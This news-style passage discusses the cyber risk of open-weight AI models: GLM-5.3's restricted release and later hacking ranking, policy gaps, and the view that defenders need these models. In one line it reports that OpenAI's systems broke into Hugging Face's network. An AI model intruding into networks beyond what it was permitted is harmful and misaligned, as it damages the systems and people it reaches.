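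Developers can harden an open-weight model only before they release it. Z.ai did something like this with GLM-5.3, which it at first offered only to selected security partners in controlled environments, according to Axios. By October, however, Epoch AI ranked it as the leading open-weight model for hacking. Governments have mostly not focused on open-weight models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary framework covers cyber-risk reviews of certain closed models but so far does not cover open ones.

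Restricting open-weight models would also take them away from defenders. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's systems broke into its network. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. If he is right, a lead of four to seven months barely gives hospitals time to prepare.
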